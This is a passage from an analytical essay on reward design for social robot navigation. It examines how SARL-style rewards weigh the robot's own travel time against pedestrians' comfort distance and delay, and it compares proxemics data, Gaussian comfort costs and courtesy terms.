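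Some researchers now use one distance for training and another for testing. Zhou and colleagues penalize the robot inside 0.2 meters but count every approach within 0.5 meters as discomfort when they evaluate it. Van Der Meer and colleagues also train at 0.2 and evaluate at 0.5. The main version of their robot kept more than 0.5 meters from everyone for about 90% of its path in the first set of tests, so a small distance in the reward doesn't always produce a robot that stays close to people. But a robot trained this way gets no penalty for passing someone at 0.3 meters, even though its designers consider that distance uncomfortable.

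A wider distance can also benefit pedestrians less than it appears to. *NavIsaacLab*'s 0.9 meters is more than four times SARL's distance, but its largest closeness penalty for one step is 0.45 points, about 2% of its goal reward of 20. In SARL's printed formula, the corresponding share is 10%. The clearance also depends on where the distance is measured from. Vaglio and colleagues measure their 0.5 meters to the pedestrian's center and give each pedestrian a body radius of 0.4 meters, which leaves at most 0.1 meters of clearance.

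### The discount is a price on the robot's time

The original reward has no term for time, but time dominates the result. For a robot that prefers 1 meter per second, a goal 10 seconds away has a discounted value of 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.349. At 11 seconds, the value is 0.314. The extra second lowers the value by 0.035, just as an explicit penalty for lateness would.

The MIT team intended this. They state their objective as minimizing an agent's expected time to reach its goal, and *Motion Planning Among Dynamic, Decision-Making Agents with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes the quantity CADRL learns as an estimate of that time.

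SARL's test results show how much the discount matters. When the simulated people could see the robot, SARL averaged 10.58 seconds a trip and a reward of 0.332. Discounting alone would give 0.9^10.58, or 0.328, so travel time accounts for nearly the whole score. The Lausanne team also tested a robot running ORCA, the collision-avoidance rule, with extra padding around people. Both robots reached the goal in 99% of runs. The ORCA robot never came within 0.2 meters of anyone, while SARL did so 2% of the time, but the ORCA robot took 1.7 seconds longer and scored 0.284. The team concluded that it "fails to obtain high rewards" because it was short-sighted and conservative.

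Chen and colleagues at MIT put the preferred speed in the exponent for numerical reasons, since slow agents would otherwise have very small values. As a side effect, a robot that prefers 0.5 meters per second loses about 5% of the goal's value for each second it waits, while one that prefers 1.5 meters per second loses about 15%. An operator who raises the preferred speed and retrains the robot therefore also gives the robot's time more weight relative to everyone's comfort, probably without meaning to.

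### Nobody else's time appears

A pedestrian's delay has no effect on the standard reward. The formula's history partly explains why. During CADRL's training, every agent was a robot running the same policy. Each agent's reward counted its own time, so together the rewards covered everyone, and the MIT team measured success by the average extra time across all agents. The Lausanne team put one trained robot among people who followed a different rule, so the reward covered only the robot's time. The team reported the robot's travel time but not the people's.

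The MIT team found that even among identical robots, self-interest often led one agent to drive straight at its goal and leave the other to yield. They fixed this with an adjustment outside the reward formula. If one agent lost less than 1 second while the other lost more than 2, they subtracted 0.1 from the value that the quicker one learned. They call this change "crucial" for discouraging aggressive behavior.

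CADRL did penalize a robot for another agent's delay, but the penalty was 0.1 whether the delay lasted 3 seconds or 3 minutes. The reward printed in the SARL paper has no such term, and neither do the later versions described here. CADRL's four-line reward formula was easy to copy, but the penalty was described separately, in a paragraph about the training procedure.

### The robot and the three pedestrians

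The sidewalk example from earlier can now be solved. The delivery robot reaches its goal after 10 seconds if it passes the commuter, the older walker and the wheelchair user, and after 16 seconds if it waits for them. It never comes closer than 0.25 meters to anyone, so the closeness penalty doesn't apply. With a preferred speed of 1 meter per second:

- PASS is worth 0.9¹⁰ = 0.35.
- WAIT is worth 0.9¹⁶ = 0.19.

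The robot passes, and the decision isn't close. The calculation leaves out the 7 seconds that the wheelchair user loses, so PASS would still be worth 0.35 if the delay were 70 seconds.

CADRL's adjustment would not have changed the outcome. If 10 seconds is the normal time for the trip, the robot has lost no time and the wheelchair user has lost more than 2 seconds, so PASS drops by 0.1, to 0.25, which is still more than 0.19.

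A wider discomfort distance would help somewhat. With *NavIsaacLab*'s distance of 0.9 meters, the robot would be penalized for passing someone at 0.25 meters. But the penalty would be the same for passing a commuter who kept walking as for passing a wheelchair user who had to back up to a driveway, if the robot was equally close to both for equally long.

### Turning weights into an exchange rate

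In the earlier example of a robot brushing past someone, we converted a weight into seconds of the robot's time. We can do the same for a published reward by calculating how many points the robot loses for an intrusion, then finding the delay that loses it the same number of points.

The robot's time and a person's space are easiest to compare when the reward includes a fixed time penalty. Shen and colleagues deduct 0.025 points at every step. A robot 0.15 meters from someone also loses 10 × (0.25 − 0.15) = 1 point for that step. Ignoring the discount, that equals the time penalty for 1 / 0.025 = 40 steps. The robot also earns no progress points during a step in which it is too close. If it moves 0.2 meters closer to its goal in that step, it forgoes another 0.8 points, which raises the total to 72 steps.

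The calculation can also expose mistakes. In *KinematicRL*'s formula, the time penalty of 0.01 applies only when no other line does. A robot that is too close to someone instead loses half the depth of the intrusion multiplied by the length of the step. With quarter-second steps (an assumed figure), it loses 0.006 points for an intrusion of 5 centimeters, less than the 0.01 it loses for a step in the open. The robot would therefore lose fewer points by edging into somebody's space, as long as it intruded by less than 8 centimeters.

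With a discount instead of a fixed charge, the exchange rate depends on how far the robot still has to go. Let T be the number of seconds left if the robot intrudes, and c the penalty for intruding. The longest delay x that the robot will accept to avoid the intrusion satisfies

0.9^T − c = 0.9^(T + x)

which gives

x = ln(1 − c / 0.9^T) / ln 0.9

Take an intrusion that lasts one second at a clearance of 0.1 meters. Van Der Meer and colleagues multiply the closeness penalty by the length of the step, so this costs about 0.05 points in total. Combined with SARL's discount, and without any progress term, it gives these rates:

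| Seconds left to the goal | Longest delay the robot accepts |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.8 s |
| 10 | 1.5 s |
| 20 | 5.0 s |
| 30 | no limit |

In the last row, the goal is worth only 0.04 points, less than the penalty, so the robot scores higher by never arriving than by intruding. Near its goal, it will barely pause to avoid the same intrusion. The pedestrian's discomfort is the same in every row, and it seems unlikely that any designer wanted people near the delivery address to get less consideration than people near the depot.

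SARL's printed formula does not multiply the penalty by the length of a time step, so the total penalty for an intrusion also depends on how many steps it spans. At four steps a second, the penalty for the same intrusion would total 0.2 points, and the robot with 10 seconds to go would accept a delay of 8.1 seconds to avoid it, instead of 1.5. Two teams using the same published weights could therefore build robots that behave quite differently around people.

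Collisions need a slightly different calculation. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) compares a successful trip, a crash halfway, and staying parked, then finds the mix of successes and crashes that scores the same as staying parked. For one published driving reward, that mix was one success for every three crashes, or a crash every 0.83 kilometers. Driving with any better record than that would score higher than staying parked.

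SARL's reward is only slightly stricter on this test. A successful 10-second trip is worth 0.349, a crash after 5 seconds is worth −0.25 × 0.9⁵ = −0.148, and staying parked is worth zero. The break-even point is 0.148 / 0.349, or 42 successful trips for every 100 crashes. Sending the robot out therefore has a higher expected reward than keeping it parked, even if it hits someone on two trips out of three.

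In the sidewalk example, the robot would accept up to a 27% chance q of hitting somebody at the outset to avoid the 6-second wait. The two options are equal when 0.349(1 − q) − 0.25q = 0.185.

In the Lausanne tests, SARL robots hit someone in 1% of runs or fewer, because in the simulation they nearly always had a way around that added little time. The small penalty for a collision makes a difference only when avoiding one would cause a long delay, as it may on a crowded sidewalk.

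### The designers' case

Designers could fairly reply that they chose these numbers to help a learning algorithm find a workable policy, not as a valuation of anything. A short reward with a few sparse events is easy to understand and has trained many robots successfully, whereas each new term can interact with the others in unexpected ways. Heavy penalties also make a robot overly cautious. When Zhu and colleagues raised the penalty for entering a discomfort zone from 0.1 to 0.6, the robot entered fewer zones but took longer to arrive, so they settled on a combination they describe as feasible but suboptimal.

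The argument from simplicity is the weakest one for leaving out pedestrians' time. A reward that is zero at almost every step gives the algorithm very little to learn from, and both original teams had to begin by imitating ORCA, CADRL from 500 recorded trajectories and SARL from 3,000 practice runs. Van Der Meer and colleagues call training a complex system on sparse rewards "notoriously sample-inefficient". Designers have responded by adding terms, mostly for the robot's own progress, speed and smoothness. The reward from Vaglio and colleagues has seven terms at every step and five more for different ways a trip can end, and it trained a robot in 41 minutes on a single consumer graphics card. It is hard to see why one more term, for pedestrians' time, would make training unmanageable.

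The worry about timid robots is better founded, since a robot that freezes also blocks people. But Zhu and colleagues did not publish detailed results for the larger penalty. The drawback they report is that the robot's trip took longer, and they don't say whether pedestrians gained or lost time. The form of the penalty may matter as much as its size. In the busiest scene that Kapoor and colleagues simulated, the robot ran out of time in 53% of runs with a simple distance penalty and in 4% with a learned comfort score instead. In their simplest scene, the distance penalty did better, with the robot running out of time in 10% of runs compared with 26% for the comfort score.

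The designers surely intended the numbers only as training signals, but that doesn't change what the robot learns, because the algorithm optimizes the weights it gets. Researchers have also used the reward outside training. The Lausanne team published average reward as a test result and marked the ORCA robot down for it. Separate tests could still catch what the reward misses, but Kabir and Mysorewala, who compared more than 100 studies, found no standard social metrics. Zhou and colleagues built an overall score for this kind of testing. They gave 40% of the weight to safety, 25% to success, 15% to comfort, 12% to the quality of the path and 8% to efficiency, which they define as the robot's own speed.

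Adding a term for pedestrians' delay would not be enough in some of these systems. Van Der Meer and colleagues and Vaglio and colleagues both make the robot invisible to the simulated people during training, so that it has to do all the avoiding itself. This probably produces robots that rely less on people to jump aside. But people who can't see a robot never slow down or step around it, so the delay term would be zero in every training run. In the simulator that Shen and colleagues built, some people react to the robot and some don't, so there would be delay to measure, but they report only the robot's time.

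## Choosing the personal space that the comfort cost protects

Designers who want a better-founded discomfort distance than the standard 0.2 meters usually turn to proxemics, a term coined by the American anthropologist Edward T. Hall. In *The Hidden Dimension* (1966), Hall divided the space around a person into four zones, and robotics papers still use his distances.

### Hall's zones and the people behind them

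| Zone | Hall's limits | In meters | What people do there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intimate | Contact to 18 inches | 0 to 0.46 | Comfort, wrestle, make love |
| Personal | 1.5 to 4 feet | 0.46 to 1.22 | Discuss personal matters |
| Social | 4 to 12 feet | 1.22 to 3.66 | Do business, attend casual gatherings |
| Public | 12 feet or more | 3.66 or more | Give speeches |

Hall began by talking to the linguist George Trager from various distances while Trager stood still. They measured each distance at which both agreed that the voice had changed. This produced eight distances, which Hall later reduced to four. He also used other senses to place the boundaries. The intimate zone ends roughly where people stop feeling each other's body heat, and the personal zone ends where one person can no longer easily take hold of the other.

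The people Hall observed and interviewed were healthy middle-class adults, mainly from the northeastern United States, many of them in business or the professions. Hall warned that his figures described this group, not Americans in general. He added that Black and Hispanic Americans and people from southern European cultures had very different habits. In the college textbook *A First Look at Communication Theory*, Griffin describes the sample as a small group of Hall's friends and complains that constant repetition has made the distances seem "set in stone".

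Hall also expected the distances to change with circumstances. Noise, dim light and anger bring people closer together. On a packed subway, strangers stand within intimate distance and cope by keeping still and looking at nothing in particular. The zones also mostly describe people who are talking or working together, rather than strangers passing on a sidewalk.

If we take the zones at face value, a robot 0.2 meters away is deep inside the intimate zone. But keeping robots out of the personal zone is often impossible. Suppose a robot 0.6 meters wide meets a pedestrian 0.5 meters wide on a 1.8-meter sidewalk. They can be at most 0.7 meters apart as they pass, so a robot required to stay 1.2 meters away could not get by.

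### From circles to stretched fields

The simplest way to turn a zone into a cost is to draw a circle around each person and penalize the robot for being inside it, as the standard reward does. Many planners instead use a Gaussian, a bell-shaped curve that is highest at the person and falls gradually with distance. They add it to a costmap, a grid over the floor in which each cell holds the cost of the robot being there.

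Lu's *Social Navigation Layers* documents an add-on of this kind for ROS, a widely used collection of robot software. The add-on places a round Gaussian cost around a standing person. For someone walking, it stretches the front half of the Gaussian, more so at higher speeds. A second option raises the cost on only one side of each person, so that the robot always passes on the person's left. This suits places where people keep right but may be wrong elsewhere. *The effect of robot speed on comfortable passing distances*, a study in the Netherlands, predicted that people would prefer being passed on the left because they keep right there.

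Other designers vary the shape further. *Socially-aware Object Transportation by a Mobile Manipulator in Static Planar Environments* (2025) uses a Gaussian devised by the roboticist Rachel Kirby, with separate spreads for a person's front, sides and rear. Mundane (2026), in *MPPI Planning with Gaussian Based Human Cost Function for Social Navigation*, gives a complete formula with numbers:

cost = exp(−½ [(a/σₐ)² + (b/σ_b)²])

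Here a is the robot's distance ahead of or behind the person, and b is its distance to one side, both in meters and measured between their positions. The spreads, σₐ and σ_b, set how quickly the cost fades. The sideways spread, σ_b, is 0.6 meters. The other spread, σₐ, is 0.5 meters behind the person and 1.2 meters plus half the walking speed in meters per second ahead of the person.

For someone walking at 1 meter per second, the spread ahead is therefore 1.7 meters. A robot 1 meter straight ahead costs exp(−½ × (1/1.7)²), or 0.84, and at 2 meters the cost falls to 0.50. The other directions fade much faster:

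| Where the robot is | Cost at 1 m | Cost at 2 m |
|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| Directly to the side | 0.25 | 0.004 |
| Directly behind | 0.14 | 0.0003 |

A slow walker gets less protection than a fast one. The comfort cost of a robot 2 meters ahead is 0.39 for someone walking at 0.5 meters per second and 0.54 for someone walking at 1.2 meters per second. This makes sense for avoiding collisions, because the faster walker will reach the robot sooner, but it is doubtful as a measure of comfort, since people who walk slowly often have the most trouble getting out of the way. The formula also requires a direction of travel, so it can't be applied to a person standing still. All of Mundane's simulated pedestrians were moving.

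Mundane put a very heavy weight on this cost. In 300 simulated runs the robot never hit anyone, while a version that treated people as fixed obstacles hit somebody in 82% of the busiest runs. But the cautious robot ran out of time in 59% of those busiest runs. Nobody rated its behavior, so the tests can't show whether the spreads match the distances people find comfortable.

Software also has to combine the fields of people standing near each other. Where two fields overlap, Lu's 2018 code keeps the higher cost. If each person alone would give a cell a cost of 100, the cell's cost stays at 100, so the robot's score is no worse for passing between the two people than for passing equally close to one of them. Mundane and *G2-Nav* (2026), another recent planner, add the fields, which would give the cell a cost of 200.

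### How much room people want from robots

Experiments with real robots give such a wide range of distances that a designer could use them to defend almost any discomfort distance. *Come Closer* (2023) had people walk up to a stationary robot receptionist and stop wherever they liked. Those who interacted with it without speaking stopped between 0.23 and 2.08 meters away, from Hall's intimate zone well into his social zone. Those who spoke to it stopped between 0.41 and 1.47 meters away.

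Kushina, Watanabe and colleagues (2025), in *SensHRPS*, fixed the distances and asked for ratings. Nineteen people aged 22 to 35 sat and chatted with Ameca, a humanoid robot 187 centimeters tall, for three minutes at each of four distances:

| Distance | Mean comfort (out of 10) |
|---|---|
| 2.0 m | 8.32 |
| 1.5 m | 7.71 |
| 1.0 m | 7.74 |
| 0.5 m | 7.64 |

Distance had a statistically significant effect on the ratings overall, but no two distances differed significantly after the team corrected for multiple comparisons. The ratings varied much more between people (standard deviation of about 2 points at each distance) than between distances. Everyone also started at 2 meters and moved closer, so people may have gotten used to the robot as the distance shrank, which would hide some of the discomfort.

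Familiarity seems to reduce the space people want from a robot. *A proxemics game between festival visitors and an industrial robot* (2021) cites an experiment in which people accepted a closer approach after one or two sessions. A robot tuned on the people who meet it daily may therefore come too close to visitors to the neighborhood, who aren't used to it. The paper also cites evidence that timid or nervous people want more room and proactive people want less.

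The evidence conflicts on how personal space varies with direction. *A proxemics game* cites a study in which people preferred a robot to approach from the front rather than the side. *Advancing a taxonomy for proxemics in robot social navigation* (Nahum, Edan and Oron-Gilad, 2025) describes studies in which people wanted more space in front, and another in which they wanted more behind, perhaps because they couldn't see who was coming. In a further study, people left less room on the side of their dominant hand. If people do want more space behind them, Mundane's field has front and back reversed for a comfort cost, though it may still work well for avoiding collisions.

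Robot type matters too. Kushina and colleagues cite reviews in which people often kept farther away from taller or more humanlike robots. Applying a distance measured with Ameca to a low delivery cart, or the reverse, would therefore be risky.

Griffin describes a study of cultural differences in which the anthropologist Michael Watson watched pairs of international students talk. Arab, Latin American, French, Italian and Turkish pairs stood closer and touched more than pairs from Germany, England, Norway, Japan, India, Pakistan or the United States. This supports Hall's general claim, but Watson studied distances between people, so his results don't establish how far a robot should stay from them. The participants in *SensHRPS* came from several countries, including Turkey, Iran, India, Russia and Germany, but nineteen people are far too few to compare countries.

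The effect of age is even harder to determine from this work. Nahum and colleagues mention one study that measured the distances children and adults preferred when approaching a robot, and another that found no significant effect of gender. The oldest participant in *SensHRPS* was 35, so a designer can't use its ratings to predict how the older walker in the sidewalk example would feel.

The research has clear gaps. Of the 34 experimental papers from 2020 to 2024 that Nahum and colleagues reviewed, 25 were laboratory studies and only one took place outdoors. Twenty-three tested a single factor, although the factors probably interact. Reporting is also incomplete, so Leichtmann and Nitsch (2020), in *Data for: How much distance do humans keep towards robots?*, had to get some of the values for their meta-analysis by email or estimate them from published figures. Leichtmann, Lottermoser and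 colleagues, in *Personal space in human-robot interaction at work*, say there is too little research on context, such as room size and how hard the person is concentrating.

Most experiments also have the robot approach a person or the person approach the robot, whereas a sidewalk robot mainly needs to pass people. *Determining Shape and Size of Personal Space of a Human* describes experiments on how to avoid a person comfortably as "largely missing". It tested a humanoid and a non-humanoid robot passing people.

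### Wheelchair users and blind pedestrians

A designer can't apply these distances to wheelchair users without measuring again. Hall interviewed healthy adults, and the participants in *SensHRPS* sat on a high chair that brought them level with the robot. Hall noticed that standing over a seated person at 4 to 7 feet has a domineering effect, so a tall robot may bother a wheelchair user at a distance that a standing person finds acceptable. A low robot may not have this effect.

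The chair's shape also affects how much space is left between robot and person at a given center-to-center distance. Suppose the footrests extend 0.6 meters ahead of the chair's center and the robot's front is 0.3 meters from its own center. When the centers are 1 meter apart, the gap between robot and footrests is only 0.1 meters. For a person on foot whose body extends 0.15 meters forward, the gap would be 0.55 meters. Mundane's formula gives both cases the same cost if the two people are moving at the same speed.

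The ratings are hard to apply to blind pedestrians because most come from people who could watch the robot. A sighted person can see that a robot is slowing down and relax. Someone who hears the motor or finds the robot with a cane has much less information, and may want more room or an audible warning. Designers would need to test both with blind people before claiming that a particular clearance is comfortable for them.

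### Extra room for unpredictable walkers

Instead of choosing one distance for everybody, a designer can let it vary from person to person. Pohland, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Stranger Danger!*, modified SARL, the crowd-navigation method from Lausanne, to give more space to people whose movements are hard to predict. Their discomfort distance for each pedestrian is

discomfort distance = 0.2 m + 1.0 m × ρ

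where ρ measures how far the person departs from ORCA, the collision-avoidance rule that simulated pedestrians often follow. In training, each simulated person's movement was a mixture of ORCA and random motion, with ρ as the random share, which rose as high as 0.5. A separate neural network learned to estimate ρ from the way each person had been moving. Someone who follows ORCA perfectly therefore gets 0.2 meters, and someone with a ρ of 0.5 gets 0.7 meters. The reward adds up the penalties for everyone who is too close, instead of counting only the nearest person.

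The team then ran 100 simulated scenes with up to 20 pedestrians, who followed three different rules. These are the results for the original SARL and two stages of the modification:

| | Original SARL | Noisy training only | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that reached the goal | 74% | 85% | 87% |
| Total collisions | 153 | 39 | 28 |
| Time in personal space | 17.0% | 13.5% | 10.8% |
| The same, hardest 5% of runs | 55.2% | 42.7% | 36.1% |

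The full method cut collisions by 82% without making trips longer on average. Most of that drop came from training among erratic pedestrians with a fixed discomfort distance, but varying the distance also helped. When the team gave the software estimates of ρ without changing the reward, collisions rose to 84, and they fell to 28 only after the discomfort distance changed too. In separate tests, robots trained with a fixed distance of more than 0.1 meters often ran out of time.

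In the sidewalk example, the method could protect the wheelchair user who has to back up to a driveway. If the network gave that person a ρ of 0.3, the discomfort distance would be 0.5 meters, and the robot would lose points for passing at 0.25 meters. People who walk straight ahead without dodging also get high estimates, which might help someone who hasn't seen the robot. But a frail person who walks slowly and steadily gets the minimum. A predictable person can still be vulnerable, and whether to give vulnerable people more weight is a separate decision.

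Pohland and colleagues estimated comfort with Kirby's formula and the share of time that the robot spent in people's personal and intimate zones, and they collected no ratings from pedestrians. They also tried the policy on a small wheeled robot, which kept farther from people who stood still or stopped than the original SARL did. They acknowledge that the approach works less well in tight spaces, where the robot has no room to keep extra distance.

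### Learning comfort from ratings

Other designers have tried to start from what people say makes them uncomfortable. *Social Robot Navigation with Adaptive Proxemics Based on Emotions* (2024) gave about 70 people a questionnaire with pictures of robots passing someone. On a five-point scale, respondents agreed fairly strongly (3.98) that they want people to stay farther away when they are angry. They disagreed (2.44) that one of the robots kept a suitable distance for an elderly person or a child. The respondents were judging on behalf of somebody else, and the anger question concerned distance from people, not robots.

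Zhu and colleagues' two-legged robot also keeps different distances from people depending on their emotions. During training, they assigned emotions to simulated pedestrians at random. On the real robot, a neural network estimates a person's emotion from their face. It can't do this for someone seen from behind, and if it wrongly classifies a person as happy, the robot leaves that person less space.

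SocNavGym, a simulator built by Kapoor and colleagues, can replace the distance penalty with a learned score. A neural network uses information about the whole scene, including where people are heading and whether they are talking to one another, to rate the disturbance from 1 (none) to 0 (extreme). The reward subtracts more points as the score falls. The robot can therefore lose points for rolling between two people in conversation even if it stays out of both their personal zones, which a distance penalty would miss.

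The learned score reduced timeouts in busy scenes, but its effect on safety was mixed. In one of the two busier scenes, total collisions rose from 2% of runs to 12%, and collisions with people rose from 0% to 6%. In the other, total collisions fell from 13% to 1%, while collisions with people stayed at 1%. The robots also did much better on the learned discomfort score, but because they were trained on it, this is weak evidence that people would feel more comfortable.

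It isn't clear whose comfort the network learned. Kapoor and colleagues describe its training data only as a "users' opinions dataset", without saying who the users were or whether a robot had ever passed them. An auditor would have to trace the original ratings before relying on the score. If the users rated diagrams on a screen, the robot has learned what looks considerate from above, and people it passes on the sidewalk may feel differently.

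Kou, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *RLSLM*, put the raters closer to the situation. They trained a virtual agent to balance the length of its route against a discomfort formula that psychologists had fitted to experiments on how people move around each other:

discomfort = (I_agent × I_person) / d²

Here d is the distance in meters, and each I depends on body width and on whether that party faces the other. The software divides the result by 10.18 and caps it at 1. For an agent heading straight toward someone who is facing it, the discomfort is 0.23 at 1 meter and 0.06 at 2 meters. If the person is facing away, it is 0.16 at 1 meter, about 30% lower. The reduction is much larger in Mundane's formula, where the cost 1 meter behind a walker is about 84% lower than the cost 1 meter in front.

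A weight, σ, sets how much discomfort counts in the reward. The team chose 0.5, which produced moderate detours. At 0 the agent took the shortest path, and at 2 they judged it overly conservative. The printed reward adds discomfort instead of subtracting it, presumably by mistake, since the agent kept farther away as σ rose. When the team removed the part of the formula that depends on which way people face, the agent crossed in front of the person in 23 of 42 test scenes, compared with 5 with the full formula.

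Thirty university students and staff, aged 18 to 29, then used virtual-reality headsets to each take the place of one of the people in the scene. They rated their comfort from 1 to 5 after each time the agent walked past. The new method averaged 4.21 over about 50 scenes, 1.12 points higher than the better of two older methods, COMPANION and ORCA.

These raters were bystanders in virtual reality, which makes their scores more useful than those of people looking at pictures. But they were young, and all had normal or corrected vision. They had no destination, and everyone in the scenes stood still, so the ratings can't reflect the annoyance of having to stop or change course. The raters were also in no danger of being knocked over, since they saw the scenes through a headset.

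### Whether distance is a fair measure of comfort

A robot can keep its distance by moving aside or by making the pedestrian move, and the comfort cost may be the same either way. For a robot 1 meter in front of someone walking at 1 meter per second, Mundane's formula gives a cost of 0.84. If the person steps 1 meter to the side and carries on in the same direction, the cost drops to 0.21, even though the robot hasn't moved.

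How much this matters depends on what the software assumes people will do. Mundane's planner compares routes on the assumption that everyone will keep moving as they are, so it doesn't rely on anyone stepping aside. A policy trained among simulated people who dodge, however, can learn that driving straight ahead rarely incurs a penalty, because the people in front usually make room. If the simulated people dodge early enough, increasing the discomfort distance might even make such a robot look more considerate without changing who gives way.

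The case for using distance anyway is mostly practical, since a robot can measure it many times a second without asking anyone anything. Closeness also bothers people, though the effect in *SensHRPS* was small. Kushina and colleagues cite an earlier study in which ten people talked with a human experimenter, and the participants' eye movements and pupils were strongly related to their discomfort at 0.5 meters.

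Measuring comfort directly is much harder. Kushina and colleagues tried to predict it using data from eye-tracking glasses. Their best model correctly classified 67% of cases as comfortable or not when tested on people it hadn't trained on. That is a modest result for a quiet room, and pedestrians aren't going to wear tracking glasses around delivery robots.

Distance therefore belongs in the objective as a rough guide to unease at close range, but the objection to treating it as proof of considerate behavior still stands. An operator that reports a robot's average clearance could also report whether the robot or the pedestrian swerved, which the robot's tracking data should show. That report would still miss people who stop and wait for the robot to pass, because they have not swerved and may have plenty of space.

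## Charging the robot for the delay it causes

A pedestrian who stops to let a robot pass loses time, even if the robot never comes near. A designer can count that loss by comparing the person's trip with a no-robot baseline, the same scene run without the robot, and charging the robot for the difference:

added delay = travel time with the robot − travel time without it

objective = robot's travel time + λ × added delay

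The weight λ is the number of seconds the robot will give up to save someone else one second. A comfort cost mostly rewards the robot for keeping its distance from people. A delay term also penalizes a robot that has frozen in a doorway, because the people behind it lose time.

Few researchers measure the delay a robot causes pedestrians. *A short methodological review on social robot navigation benchmarking* (Chhetri, Torrejón and colleagues, 2025) examined 85 papers that proposed navigation algorithms. Its table of the metrics in use has one entry for getting in pedestrians' way, the average angle between people's heading and the direct line to their goal, and none for pedestrians' travel time.

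### The courtesy term

Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, worked out a term of this kind for self-driving cars. They had noticed that as planners got better at predicting how drivers would react, the cars began to cut people off and inch into intersections to go first. Their remedy was to change the objective:

car's objective = car's own cost + λ × courtesy term

courtesy term = max(0, human's cost − human's cost in the alternative)

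The human's cost covers safety, speed, comfort and progress toward the goal, so a driver who has to brake hard counts as inconvenienced even if the delay is short. The alternative is an imagined version of the same scene in which the robot car isn't there or behaves in some specified way. The max(0, …) keeps the term from falling below zero.

In simulation, a higher λ made the car leave a bigger gap when it merged in front of a human driver. When the driver was going slightly faster, the car merged behind instead. At an intersection, a car with the courtesy term waited for an oncoming driver before turning left, while a car without it turned at once and forced the driver to brake.

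Sun and colleagues also tested whether people drive this way. They fitted two objectives to 100 recorded lane changes on a California highway, one with a courtesy term and one without, and used each to predict 53 others. The objective with the courtesy term came closer to what the drivers had done. But the team doubted that copying human drivers is a good way to choose λ, because people may not drive the way we want robots to.

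They charged the car only for leaving the driver worse off than in the alternative, and gave it no credit for leaving the driver better off. They decided against charging it for the driver's whole cost because that would include costs the car hadn't caused, which might make it too timid. They also cited evidence that people feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. That evidence is a weak argument for giving no credit at all, since people who dislike losses still value gains.

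Charging a robot only for the costs it adds matters most when it is choosing between places. Suppose one street is empty and another has 30 people on it, each of whom takes 60 seconds to walk the block. If the objective counts all of their walking time, choosing the busy street adds 1,800 person-seconds to the robot's cost, even if the robot delays nobody. If the objective counts only the delay the robot causes, the busy street adds nothing until somebody has to slow down.

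### What to compare the trip with

Sun and colleagues considered three alternatives: the robot is absent, the robot does whatever helps the person most, or the robot carries on as it was. All three gave the same result in most of their scenes. The exception was a driver waiting to turn right as the robot car approached from the left. If the car were absent or helpful, the driver could turn immediately, so under those alternatives a courteous car slowed down and let the driver go first. If the car carried on as it was, the driver would have to slow down anyway, so the car caused no extra delay by keeping its speed, and it went first.

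The same thing happens in the sidewalk example, where the robot arrives after 10 seconds if it passes and 16 if it waits. Take only the wheelchair user, who loses 7 seconds if the robot passes, and set λ at 1:

| Alternative | Delay in the alternative | Total for PASS | Total for WAIT | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot absent | 0 s | 10 + 7 = 17 | 16 + 0 = 16 | WAIT |
| Robot yielding | 0 s | 10 + 7 = 17 | 16 + 0 = 16 | WAIT |
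| Robot carrying on | 7 s | 10 + 0 = 10 | 16 + 0 = 16 | PASS |

If delay is measured against a baseline in which the robot is absent or yields, the robot waits when λ is above 6/7, or about 0.86. If the baseline is the robot carrying on, it does not wait at any value of λ.

The floor at zero causes this difference. Waiting leaves the wheelchair user 7 seconds better off than the carrying-on alternative does, but the robot gets no credit for that. Without the floor, WAIT would total 16 − 7 = 9 and PASS would still total 10, so the robot would wait. It would wait under all three alternatives, because subtracting the same number from both totals doesn't change which is lower.

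The robot's own behavior also determines the baseline of carrying on, because the planner recalculates it at every step from the car's previous action. A car that is already pushing ahead therefore incurs no penalty for continuing. Sun and colleagues included this alternative out of fairness to the car's passenger, whose time matters too. A delivery robot has no passenger, though its customer is waiting, and Sun and colleagues suggest giving courtesy more weight when a vehicle is empty.

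The other two alternatives differ when even a yielding robot is in the way. Suppose the sidewalk is so narrow that the wheelchair user needs 3 seconds to get around a stationary robot. The robot is charged for those 3 seconds under the robot-absent alternative, but not under the yielding alternative, which treats them as unavoidable. The robot makes the same choice between passing and waiting in either case, but the size of the charge matters to an operator deciding whether to send a robot down that sidewalk at all. The robot-absent alternative seems right for that decision, because the operator could leave the robot at the depot.

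A courtesy term protects only the people it covers. In one simulated scene, Sun and colleagues' car backed up to block another car so that the human driver could get past undisturbed. The objective didn't include the other car's delay, so there was no penalty for blocking it. The team acknowledges that being courteous to many people at once needs more work.

### What SARL's speed cost other people

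van der Heiden, Mirus and van Hoof (2020), in *Social Navigation with Human Empowerment driven Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much time the standard reward costs the people around the robot. They tested SARL, which uses that reward, among five simulated people who followed ORCA. As a baseline, they made a robot invisible to the people, who therefore walked as if it weren't there. They also tested a method of their own, which they call SCR, for "socially compliant robot".

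The averages below are theirs. The last two columns convert them to person-seconds, and the final total counts a second of the robot's time the same as a second of a person's.

| | Robot's time | Average human time | Delay added to five people | Total time, robot included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invisible robot | 11.5 s | 9.1 s | 0 | 57.0 s |
| SARL | 10.6 s | 10.7 s | 8.0 s | 64.1 s |
| SCR | 10.9 s | 9.1 s | 0 | 56.4 s |

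SARL arrived 0.9 seconds sooner than the invisible robot, while the five people lost a total of 8 seconds, or almost 9 seconds for each second the robot gained. Compared with SCR, SARL gained only 0.3 seconds for the same 8-second loss. The team attributes this to SARL having learned that people would avoid it.

In one reported run, SARL reached its goal after 9.2 seconds, when only two of the five people had reached theirs. It had overtaken two people and made a third person change course. In the same scene, SCR paused to let all three go by and arrived after 10.5 seconds, by which time all five people had reached their goals.

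The standard reward doesn't include any of this. SARL averaged 0.334 on it over 500 tests and SCR averaged 0.331, so a team that compared the two on reward alone would narrowly prefer SARL, even though it delayed everybody.

These results come from simulations of one small crowd, and van der Heiden and colleagues report average times without any measure of spread. The average delay could be zero even if one person lost several seconds, as long as others gained a little.

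### Keeping people's options open

SCR's reward contains no term for delay. It combines the standard reward with a measure of human empowerment, an idea from information theory about how much a person's choice of action affects what happens to them next:

empowerment(z) = max over ω of [H(u | z) − H(u | z, z′)]

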